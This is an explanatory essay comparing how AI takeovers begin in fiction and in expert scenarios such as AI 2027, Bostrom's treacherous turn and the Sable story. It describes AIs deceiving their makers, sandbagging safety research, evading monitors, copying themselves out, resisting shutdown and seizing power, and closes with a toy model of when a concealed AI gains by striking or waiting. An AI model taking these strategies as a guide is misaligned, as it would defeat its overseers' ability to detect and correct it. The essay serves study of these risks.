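# How AI takeovers begin in fiction and in expert scenarios: open attack, hidden preparation and gradual loss of control

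## What counts as the beginning of an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot regain control. Writers have imagined it for more than a century. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. More recently, researchers and forecasters have written takeover scenarios as serious guesses about what could happen, and many of these begin quite differently from the popular stories.

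In the film *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network in charge of American defences, starts a nuclear war against humanity. The attack is obvious to the survivors, who know their enemy well enough to organise against it.

AI 2027, a forecast in story form published in 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project, has no open attack for most of its length. In the darker of its two endings, an AI system at a fictional company called OpenBrain hides its aims from the people who built it. It designs a successor loyal to itself, and that successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in the US government. The economy booms, most diseases become curable, and the people who had warned about AI become a joke. Most people still believe the problem of AI safety has been solved when, in mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that have spread quietly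 through the major cities.

Skynet's takeover has a clear beginning, but the one in the forecast could be dated to the AI's first deception in 2027, the month in which humans lost their last real chance to stop it, or the killing in 2030. People who talk about "the day the machines take over" assume that these all happen at the same time.

### Takeover, loss of control and misalignment

The definition of a takeover doesn't require robots, hatred or even a change of government. Late in AI 2027, leaders and managers still appear to be in charge, but AI systems make the decisions that matter.

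Policy writers more often use "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote for policymakers, uses it for cases where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is somewhat broader than takeover. An AI program that copied itself across the internet and resisted every attempt to delete it would arguably be out of control, even if it never came close to deciding humanity's future.

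A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Developers can create one by accident because they do not write down an AI's aims line by line. The aims come out of training, which can go subtly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of collecting the coin, but the two behaviours looked the same until the coin moved.

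Saying that present AI systems have "aims" goes beyond what anyone knows. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. Much safety research therefore uses a more modest definition of alignment, that AI behaves as intended.

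A misaligned AI has not necessarily taken over. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out that people might still control a misaligned system if their safety measures were good enough. They also reviewed 19 empirical studies of the traits that a power-seeking AI would need, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Expert views on such scenarios range from thinking them implausible to taking human extinction seriously as an outcome.

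### Onset, point of no return and recognition

Onset is the start of the process that ends in takeover, whether or not anyone notices it. This definition is hard to apply to events as they happen, because it depends on how they end. In both endings of AI 2027, a system called Agent-4 secretly does poor work in early autumn on the research most likely to expose it. In one ending the AIs take over, so the sabotage is part of the onset. In the other, as the AI Futures Project recalls in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, which makes the same sabotage part of a near miss. Someone watching in September could not have known which ending would follow.

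The point of no return is when humans can no longer regain control. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that this is the date to care about, and that it can come years before any AI visibly rules. Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of AI 2027, was writing for people planning careers in AI safety. A plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is useless if the chance to prevent a takeover disappears in ten, even if AI systems take another decade to assume power.

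Kokotajlo's definition is the day on which the people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their power to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers are about to build their own and can't be convinced of the danger in time. In another, there is no very capable AI, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or company can be convinced to take the risk seriously. A stricter test would be whether humans in general have lost the ability to regain control. The persuasion example might meet Kokotajlo's definition but not this stricter test, because the public could, in principle, start taking the risk seriously again.

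A point of no return is hard to date under either definition, because it depends on what people could have done but did not. Even the omniscient narrator of AI 2027 can say only "in retrospect" that December 2027 was "probably" the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. If humans lose influence gradually over many years, there may be no single date. Kokotajlo allows for this, and for the possibility that the loss began years ago and is still going on.

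Recognition is the point at which people in general, not just a few who know or suspect, understand that a takeover is under way. In AI 2027 the company's safety team assembles evidence against Agent-4, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. This looks a lot like recognition, and it comes two months before the point of no return. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is close behind, and the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the system. By the following year the alarm has faded. AI 2027 presents this as plausible, which suggests that an early scare does not guarantee recognition later.

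### Three orders of events

What people can do about an AI takeover depends heavily on whether they recognize it before or after the point of no return. This timing distinguishes three types of takeover: open attack, hidden preparation and gradual loss of control.

Declared hostility means an announcement, an ultimatum or an open attack that shows everyone the AI is an opponent. People recognise the threat before the point of no return, so they can fight back. They may still lose, as they do in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), where a defence computer makes its demands openly and uses its control of the missiles to enforce them.

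Experts write about open attacks too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which players took the roles of the US president's top national security officials. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, for reasons nobody knew. RAND ran the exercise four times with different players, who favoured widely varying and often incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

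The exercise suggests that people may not immediately recognize an open attack by AI. Everyone could see the damage on the first day, but they could not recognize the attack for what it was until somebody worked out who was responsible. Many players also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents were already so widespread. The scenario belongs with declared hostility because officials learn what they face while they can still act, but it fits that category less clearly than Skynet does.

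In a covert onset, an AI deliberately hides its aims and preparations, and people recognise the takeover only at or after the point of no return. In the dark ending of AI 2027, they recognise it about two and a half years after that point. The gap can also be close to zero. In the 2003 version of *Battlestar Galactica*, machines that pass for human gain access to the defence systems of twelve inhabited planets and sabotage them. The population learns of the plan when the nuclear attack arrives and its warships shut down. If people expose the plot early enough, as in the other ending of AI 2027, they prevent the takeover.

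In a gradual loss of control, human influence shrinks step by step as tasks and decisions pass to AI, with no need for a plot or an attack. The *Singapore Consensus* lists this as one route to loss of control, in which AI systems slowly accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. People may recognize it late, or never agree that anything has gone wrong, because each step can look like a sensible purchase or a better service. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a partial fictional example. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, and they take over one activity after another because almost everything carries some risk. They also use medicine to make unhappy people content, which is more deliberate than a gradual drift, but they never declare war, and they sincerely describe what they are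 doing as help.

| Type | When recognition comes | Example from fiction | Example from expert writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared hostility | Before the point of no return | *The Terminator*: a nuclear war | Smith and colleagues: a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents |
| Covert onset | At or after the point of no return | *Battlestar Galactica* (2003): hidden sabotage of the defences | AI 2027, dark ending: a trusted AI conceals its aims |
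| Gradual loss of control | Late, disputed or never | "With Folded Hands": robots take over every human activity | *Singapore Consensus*: AI slowly accrues influence over the economy, culture and government |

Covert and gradual takeovers are easy to confuse because neither raises an early alarm. A covert start requires an agent with its own aims and a reason to hide them, so an investigator could in principle find evidence of the concealment. A gradual loss of control may involve thousands of ordinary systems doing roughly what their buyers wanted, so an investigator could inspect every one without finding a conspirator.

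Hidden preparation and gradual loss of control might look identical to an ordinary citizen for years. In AI 2027's account of 2028, people lose their jobs to AI and are happy about it, officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations, and money pours into automated factories. All of that would also fit a story of gradual loss of control, and it counts as hidden preparation only because the AI has a hidden purpose.

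A takeover that begins with hidden preparation or gradual loss of control can also end in an open attack, as in the dark ending of AI 2027. A society that had become dependent on AI without any plot could also be attacked if the systems running its economy and armies later came to treat people as an obstacle. We can therefore infer little about how a takeover began from a violent ending. A reader who remembers only the bioweapons in AI 2027 might mistakenly group it with *The Terminator*.

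Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) instead compares seven scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, how many systems are involved and what goals those systems have. These criteria are sensible for prevention, but they do not establish what the public would notice, or when. Speed is a particularly poor guide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously", but a hidden plot can also unfold slowly.

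### A difference of emphasis

Fiction and expert scenarios both include open attacks and quiet takeovers. Fiction has had hidden plots and machines that help people too much for generations, and RAND built an exercise around a robot insurgency. Experts do not give the quiet routes equal attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control erodes. Its chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind and sets the passive kind aside in a footnote. Uuk and colleagues also leave passive loss out of their review, because they consider an AI that resists correction the most severe and least reversible case.

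Popular stories and expert scenarios differ in emphasis. The best-known stories centre on a break that everyone can see, while many of the most discussed expert scenarios have no such break until it is too late to respond, or have none at all. This raises the questions of why storytellers favour the visible break when they plainly know other ways to begin, and whether their preference misleads people about how much warning they would get. The characters in AI 2027 are badly misled about this. They know that the AIs could overpower them, but they take every week without "dramatic AI treachery" as a further reason to trust the AIs.

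## How films, plays and novels stage the break

The famous AI takeovers in fiction begin less openly than their reputation suggests. In *R.U.R.*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and the *Terminator* films, ordinary people get little or no warning they can act on, and the machines already hold the weapons by the time their hostility is plain. These stories still count as declared hostility because a proclamation, a broadcast or a long war eventually makes clear to everyone who the enemy is.

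### The robots' proclamation in *R.U.R.*

In the English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a factory on a remote island makes robots from a synthetic living substance and sells them by the thousand. The robots revolt ten years after the opening scene, and there are many warning signs before they do. Workers in America have smashed robots, people have given the robots guns to use against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers and fought wars with them.

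In Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., nobody on the island has had a letter or telegram for a week when the revolt begins. The last newspapers to arrive report that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians, that no humans were born again in the past week, and that robots at Le Havre have formed an organisation and issued a manifesto to robots everywhere. The servant reading the papers aloud does not understand the manifesto and moves on to a report of a murder. Harry Domin, who runs the island's robot factory, does understand it. He ordered a gunboat six months ago because "there were signs", and he now gives it to his wife, Helena, as an anniversary present so as not to worry her.

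A robot called Radius also warns Helena, telling her that he wants to be master over people. She decides he is mad and feels sorry for him. She writes a note to save him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective robots, and by the afternoon he is leading the attack.

Before that, the managers drink to the end of the revolt because the regular mail boat has come into view exactly on time. They assume that if the timetable still holds, everything else does too. But the boat is on time because robots are running it, and it carries only bales of leaflets.

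In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots address their leaflets to other robots, although the words "proclaim man our enemy, and an outlaw in the universe" sound like a declaration of war. The leaflets order every robot to kill all humans, spare the factories and railways, and then return to work. The order takes effect on receipt, and humans find out because they happen to read it too. By then the robots have taken the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

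The people in the house run twelve hundred volts through the garden railing and kill five robots, but this doesn't help for long. They might have secured passage off the island by trading the secret formula for making robots, without which the robots will die out in about twenty years. But Helena burned the formula that morning, hoping to put an end to the factory. The robots kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

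The characters in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* spend part of their last hour arguing about when they lost. The most convincing answer comes from Busman, the business manager, who blames the sheer number of robots. The factory kept filling customers' orders, so robots were bound to become stronger than people eventually. Universities had petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refused, and governments wanted more soldiers. On Busman's account, the play is mostly a story of gradual loss of control that ends in an uprising. Čapek might have agreed. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply to critics who dwelt on the robots, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

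### Colossus and the two ultimatums

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor so that no enemy can interfere with it, which also leaves its owners unable to interfere. A commentary on a University of Southern California website, *Colossus*, points out that the plot only works if audiences accept that both superpowers have irrevocably given up control of their missiles.

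Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to be linked to it. The two governments agree, but cut the link in alarm when the computers begin exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. The computers demand that the link be restored. When the governments refuse, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link in time for Colossus to intercept the missile heading for Texas, but the missile Colossus fired destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

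The public never hears about this first ultimatum. The American government announces that a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviet government blames a large meteorite. For some time afterwards, only a few officials and scientists know that they are taking orders from a computer.

The world learns of the takeover well after the fact, when Colossus arranges a worldwide broadcast to deliver its second ultimatum, the one people remember. TCM's *The Forbin Project* gives the opening as "This is the voice of world control. I bring you peace." Colossus offers listeners peace with plenty or the peace of the dead. It admits that it has already killed thousands to establish control, and it sets off two missiles in their silos as a lesson to anyone who interferes.

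People's options differ greatly between these two moments. After the missile exchange, Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, reasons that its only real power is the missiles. The two governments start swapping the detonators for fakes under cover of routine maintenance, a job they expect to take three years. The plan is sensible and depends on officials having recognised the threat early. But Colossus has been watching the whole time, and it sets off missiles in both countries.

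According to TCM, one of the working titles of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* was *The Day the World Changed Hands*, but it is hard to say which day that was. If Colossus could see through any plan that humans were able to carry out, the point of no return was the day the president switched it on, and nobody noticed because they were celebrating. If a better-hidden plan might have worked, the point came later.

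### Skynet's beginnings

The *Terminator* series has told the story of Skynet's attack several times, and the versions differ. In the first film (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the war to Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. He says the military trusted Skynet to run everything, and Skynet decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. Skynet made no announcement, and Reese says of the survivors that "nobody even knew who started it". They lived through a nuclear war and learned only later that a machine was behind it.

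*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a timetable for the takeover. The company Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of military computers, and its unmanned bombers perform perfectly. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense", in a line quoted by SecurityWeek's *For Some, So-Called ‘Skynet Day’ Came too Close to Sci-Fi* (2026). Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian response will destroy its enemies at home.

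In this version the warning lasts for minutes or less, and only the operators get it. They start the fight by trying to shut the system down almost as soon as it becomes self-aware, and the film leaves open what Skynet would have done otherwise. For the previous twenty-five days, the public has heard only that a new defence system is working well. Then three billion people die in what looks from the ground like a war between the United States and Russia. Sarah Connor, the one person who tried to raise the alarm, is in a psychiatric hospital when the film begins.

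In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a computer virus is spreading through networks around the world, and nobody can stop it. America's most senior military officer presses General Robert Brewster to give Skynet, a military AI, access to the military's systems so that it can remove the virus. Brewster gives in. But the virus is Skynet itself, so the humans have handed over their defences to fix a problem that Skynet was causing. Skynet takes control of the armed drones in Brewster's building, kills the staff and later launches the missiles.

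This is a covert onset, in which the AI hides what it is, spreads in disguise and gains power by appearing useful. It misleads even John Connor, Sarah's son, who learned as a child that Skynet would attack. He spends the last part of the film racing to blow up its central computer, which does not exist because Skynet is now a program running on machines all over the world. The ending, which SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3* entry sums up as "Find your significant other and hide", takes him to a fallout shelter with equipment too old to fight anything.

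Skynet is known as the AI that declares war mostly because of what it does after its first strike. It builds machines to hunt survivors and puts others in camps. The second film's opening narration, as quoted from the screenplay in an essay hosted by the digital-art organisation Rhizome, says the survivors of the nuclear fire lived "only to face a new nightmare", the war against the machines. Skynet could have tried to stay hidden after passing off its first strike as a Russian one, but it shows itself almost at once and fights in the open for decades.

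The war also lets humans learn how the machines work, organise an army under John Connor and, in the first film's account, destroy Skynet's defence grid in 2029. Skynet kills billions of people but never gets humanity past the point of no return. Its takeover fails because it leaves survivors who know what they are fighting.

### Stories without a break

Some older stories have no attack. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Forster writes that people served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", until each worker understood only one small part and no one understood the whole. When it begins to fail, the first signs are blemishes in the music and beds that don't appear. People complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. A man named Kuno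 tells his mother that the Machine is stopping, and she finds the idea absurd. When the Machine finally stops, nearly everyone dies.

It is debatable whether E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" depicts an AI takeover, because the Machine has no obvious aims and never has to defeat anyone. But people do lose control of it, though Forster doesn't say when. He doesn't mention the death or retirement of the last person who could have repaired the whole Machine, which must have happened at some point.

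In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), by contrast, the robots arrive openly, setting up a shop and offering free trials. Underhill, who sells older and clumsier household robots, sees them take over his town within days. He and his neighbours can see what is happening, but the robots never behave like an enemy, because they refuse people nothing except permission to do anything risky. Underhill's lodger, who invented the robots, tries to destroy the computer that controls them. He fails, and they operate on his brain, which leaves him cheerful and no longer interested in stopping them. People in this story can recognise the takeover, but that recognition doesn't last, because the robots treat it as a form of unhappiness.

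Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) comes closest to the hidden takeovers that AI researchers write about, although Asimov presents the takeover as a good thing. Four computers, called the Machines, plan the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed small errors that the Machines are supposed to be incapable of making, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule. He tours the world looking for sabotage and finds nothing conclusive, then consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology.

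Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. Each one slightly damages the career of a member of an anti-Machine movement. The Machines have worked out that humanity would suffer if the movement destroyed them, so they are easing its members out of positions of influence, with as little harm as possible. Byerley protests that mankind has then "lost its own say in its future", and Calvin replies that it never really had any. The public doesn't know what is happening, because the only evidence is a pattern in minor production figures. Calvin is the only person able to read that pattern, and she approves of what the Machines are doing.

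Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) works on a much smaller scale. A young programmer, Caleb, spends a week at the isolated house of his employer, Nathan, testing whether a robot called Ava has a mind. During power cuts that she causes, Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan, and he decides to help her escape. Nathan eventually reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house and travels to a city, where she passes as human in the crowd. This is an escape rather than a takeover, and the film ends before showing what she does with her freedom.

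Recent films have combined hidden and open beginnings. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity sinks a Russian submarine by showing its crew an enemy vessel that isn't there. Intelligence chiefs discover that it has been inside their networks and have rooms full of clerks copy archives on typewriters. They don't tell the public, partly because each government would rather own the Entity than destroy it. The crisis becomes open in the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), when the Entity seizes the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time and the American president has to consider striking the other nuclear powers first.

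Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023) reverses the convention by starting with a break that everybody saw. A nuclear explosion has destroyed Los Angeles, and the American government has blamed AI, banned it and gone to war against the part of Asia that shelters it. Well into the film, an AI character says that a human coding mistake caused the explosion and that humans blamed the machines for it. If he is right, AI never attacked, and a society has organised itself for a decade in response to an accident. The players in RAND's exercise had similar difficulty deciding whom to blame.

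### How common is each kind?

No published study seems to have taken a large body of fiction and recorded how each AI takeover begins, who in the story knows about it and when. The closest is Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), which surveyed 300 works and sorted the material by what people hope and fear from AI. Uprisings are among the fears, but the sorting does not show how many of them came without warning. The works discussed here were chosen because they are famous or instructive, so they can't support a claim about how most takeover stories begin.

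Counting the stories of each type would also be hard, because some fit more than one. A coder who records the most dramatic event would class *Terminator 3* as an open attack, while one who records the AI's first hostile act would class it as hidden preparation. *R.U.R.* could go under all three headings. The coder would also have to decide whether a short story read by a few thousand people should count for as much as a film seen by a hundred million. It clearly shouldn't if the aim is to learn what audiences have absorbed, but it probably should if the aim is to learn what writers have imagined.

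### What the audience knows

In most of these stories, including many about stealthy takeovers, the audience learns what is happening long before the public in the story does. Critics call this dramatic irony, an old device in which the audience knows something a character doesn't, such as that the cup he is drinking from is poisoned.

| Work | What the public in the story knows before the open break | What the audience knows by then |
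|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Newspapers have reported massacres and a robot manifesto | Also that the factory's managers are frightened, and that Radius wants to rule people |
| *Colossus* | A missile test went wrong and a meteorite hit Siberia | Two computers fired missiles to get their way |
| *Terminator 3* | A computer virus is causing trouble | Skynet is about to start a nuclear war |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | The machines have kept away for forty years | They are back, and one has seduced a scientist to get into the defence network |
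| *Dead Reckoning* | Nothing | An AI has sunk a submarine and broken into intelligence networks |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Nothing | Nothing until the final conversation |

Viewers of *Colossus* watch events from the control room. Viewers of *Terminator 3* have a robot from the future to explain things, and they know from the subtitle, *Rise of the Machines*, what to expect. Both audiences see characters who have no warning, and may feel how terrible that is, but they feel it as suspense, which requires knowing what is coming. They never share the experience of those characters, who have a new defence system and no particular reason to think about it.

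The clues look obvious to viewers because they already know the answer, which limits how well a story about a hidden AI can convey being deceived by one. General Brewster seems foolish to them for switching Skynet on. But he knew only that a virus was crippling the country's networks and that a powerful tool might remove it, and using that tool under pressure from his superiors was fairly ordinary.

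Asimov's story is a real exception, because the reader has the same dull production reports as Byerley and can't see what they mean until Calvin explains. *Ex Machina* is a partial exception. The viewer mostly sees what Caleb sees, and many viewers presumably want Ava to escape and trust her much as he does, so they can be taken in too. But the deception lasts under two hours, and anyone watching a film about a robot locked in a remote laboratory half expects trouble.

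A story that completely hid the AI's deception from its audience would, for most of its length, be about helpful software that works. Few writers would attempt that, for reasons that have more to do with storytelling than with AI. Expert scenarios mostly don't attempt it either. The narrator of AI 2027 tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned while OpenBrain's staff are still trying to find out.

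## When a hostile AI would hide and when it would declare itself

Skynet attacks as soon as its operators try to shut it down, and Colossus starts issuing orders soon after it gets control of the missiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI whose aims conflicted with its makers' would instead have good reason to cooperate while they could stop it, and to show its hostility only when they couldn't.

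### The treacherous turn

A hostile AI that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because its operators could shut it down or change its aims, and would be more likely to do so if it alarmed them. Operators can therefore learn little from a weak AI's good behaviour about what it would do with more power. Bostrom made this argument against a proposal to test a new AI in a confined environment and release it only if it behaves well. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a threshold of ability past which an AI can resist its operators and no longer needs to fake friendliness.

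Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates even better as it gets smarter, and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

He also imagined how this would look from outside. Driverless vehicles crash and military drones kill bystanders, but smarter software makes fewer of these mistakes, so people conclude from years of experience that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and whole industries depend on going ahead. When a very capable AI then passes a careful test, its makers let it out. Bostrom's point is that more intelligence makes a weak AI safer but makes an already smart one more dangerous.

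Some treacherous turns would involve little or no deception beforehand. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so its helpfulness is sincere. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody inspecting the AI before then could have found a plot, because there wasn't one. The AI would have something to hide only if it thought of the electrodes before it was strong enough to use them.

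Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that still depends on them for its improvement. In the second, it becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself rapidly. In the third, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, conceals its abilities and pretends to be docile while it gathers resources. The last phase, overt implementation, begins when it no longer needs secrecy. The AI might start by attacking humanity and any machines that could oppose it, or people might die because its construction projects destroy their environment.

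Bostrom's third phase, covert preparation, can last a long time, and the fourth, open action, starts only when the AI expects to win. If the AI has judged its strength correctly, people won't recognize the takeover until it is too late to stop it.

### Two recent versions

The race ending of AI 2027, in which humanity dies, follows Bostrom's argument with the large difference that people catch the AI early. An older system that monitors Agent-4 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as though it had been spending effort on doing the work badly. Agent-4 never tries to break out of its data centre, because it expects OpenBrain to let it design its successor as long as it seems trustworthy. It becomes more careful after the committee votes to keep using it. Its successor, Agent-5, works out what kinds of evidence would make the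 committee stop it and ensures that none turn up.

By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it judges the risk too high because people could probably still shut it down. Instead it gives officials excellent advice, trades favours between them, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. It gets its weapons by persuading the American military that China is building terrible ones, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries let AI plan new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

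The two AIs then propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, that is supposed to care about everyone but actually serves the aims of the AIs that designed it. Consensus-1 has no rival and few people suspect it, but it still waits "unusually long (by human standards)", because more power makes success more certain. It keeps its purpose secret, but everyone can see the drones, the factories and the treaty. It even asks permission to build on land where people live, and gets it.

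The second story appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In the story, as SuperSummary's study guide to the book recounts it, a company called Galvanic leaves a new AI, Sable, working overnight on hard mathematics. Within an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the company's monitors can no longer recognise thoughts of escape. Sable solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the then unproven Riemann hypothesis. A proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document accompanying a video version of the story.

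Galvanic sells Sable to large companies, and the copies running there begin to work together. They steal Sable's files so that one copy can run where nobody is watching. Over the following months, Sable earns money, befriends isolated people, and sabotages rival AI developers. But it can't reach some military laboratories, and one of them might produce a competing AI, so it turns to violence. It arranges a pandemic that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatment, and robots take over the work of the dead. About three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable becomes superintelligent and starts openly remaking the planet.

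Yudkowsky and Soares change the order of Bostrom's phases. Bostrom's AI improves itself first and then prepares in secret. Their AI, Sable, would do the same, but it doesn't know how to make itself smarter without altering its own aims, which is the alignment problem its makers had with it. For three years it therefore needs human civilisation to keep the power stations and data centres running, so it has a reason to stay hidden even after it has started killing people.

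| What the AI is doing | What outsiders see in AI 2027 | What outsiders see in the Sable story |
|---|---|---|
| Forming hostile aims | A leaked memo and a few months of alarm | Nothing |
| Gaining influence | Superb advice and a booming economy | New software, and cyberattacks that look like the work of human hackers |
| Gaining physical power | An arms race, then a peace treaty and robot factories | A pandemic that authorities blame on a researcher, then AI-designed treatments and robot workers |
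| Acting openly | Sudden mass death | The physical transformation of the Earth, for those still alive |

The pandemic makes the Sable story hard to classify by what people notice. Everybody knows a catastrophe is happening, and the arrested researcher even says an AI suggested the experiment, but the records show his AI warning him against it. The story still counts as a covert onset because people can see the disaster but not the opponent behind it.

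Jakub Kraus doubts that people would be so slow to suspect an AI. In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), he points out that intelligence agencies in the story blame every advanced cyberattack on human hackers and that nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He finds this "seriously implausible" in a world with AI as capable as Sable. His objection has become stronger since July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gave investigators a precedent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who mostly agrees with the book, also expects that plenty of people would suspect something, but in *Book Review* he presumes that their suspicion "would not change the final outcome very much".

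Both could be right about different parts of the story. Suspicion in the first weeks might have led Galvanic to withdraw Sable from its customers. After the pandemic, even proof might not have helped, because switching off the AI would have stopped the treatments.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once. It would then have needed to hide much less. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they say they made the company fairly cautious so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. Kraus disagrees that Galvanic is careful, since it does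 no real safety testing before the release.

*More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, objects that the story relies on AI going quickly from subhuman to superhuman at most intellectual tasks, an assumption the book spends little time defending. The assumption matters for secrecy because, if abilities grow slowly and unevenly, many weaker systems will come before Sable, and some may try similar things and fail where people can see.

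### A small model of timing

A simple example illustrates the choice between striking and waiting. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for real systems. Suppose an AI can strike in any of five periods, numbered 0 to 4. If nobody has caught it by then, its chance of winning is 10% in period 0, then 25%, 50%, 70% and 77% in the later periods. Each period of waiting brings a 10% risk that people discover it and shut it down. Its overall chance of success is its chance of winning in the period it chooses, multiplied by its chance of lasting that long. For period 2, that is 50% × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%.

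| Period of the strike | Chance of winning if still undetected | Overall chance with a 10% risk per period | Overall chance with a 70% risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 40.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 51% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 77% | 50.5% | 0.6% |

If the risk of discovery is 10% per period, the AI does best to wait until period 3. Waiting one more period would raise its chance of winning by a tenth, from 70% to 77%, which doesn't quite make up for another 10% risk of discovery. With no risk, it would wait until period 4. Consensus-1 is in roughly this position, so it makes sense for it to wait.

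With a 70% risk per period, the AI in this example should attack at once, even though it would fail nine times out of ten. Skynet is in a similar position in *Terminator 2*, where its operators are already trying to shut it down. An early open attack would therefore be a sign that an AI was under threat. It would also have a benefit for people, who would probably survive the attack and learn what the AI was trying to do.

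The risk of discovery can also represent anything else that would end the AI's chances, such as a decision to replace it with a newer model or the arrival of a stronger rival. Sable, for example, isn't about to be exposed, but the military laboratories it fears have made waiting dangerous.

Better monitoring gives the AI a reason to attack earlier and lowers its chance of success. If the risk of discovery is 30% per period, the AI does best to attack in period 2, and its overall chance of success falls to 24.5%. Because it is weaker at that point, a failed and visible attack becomes more likely relative to a successful one. A safety team would probably accept that trade, though a failed attack could still harm people nearby.

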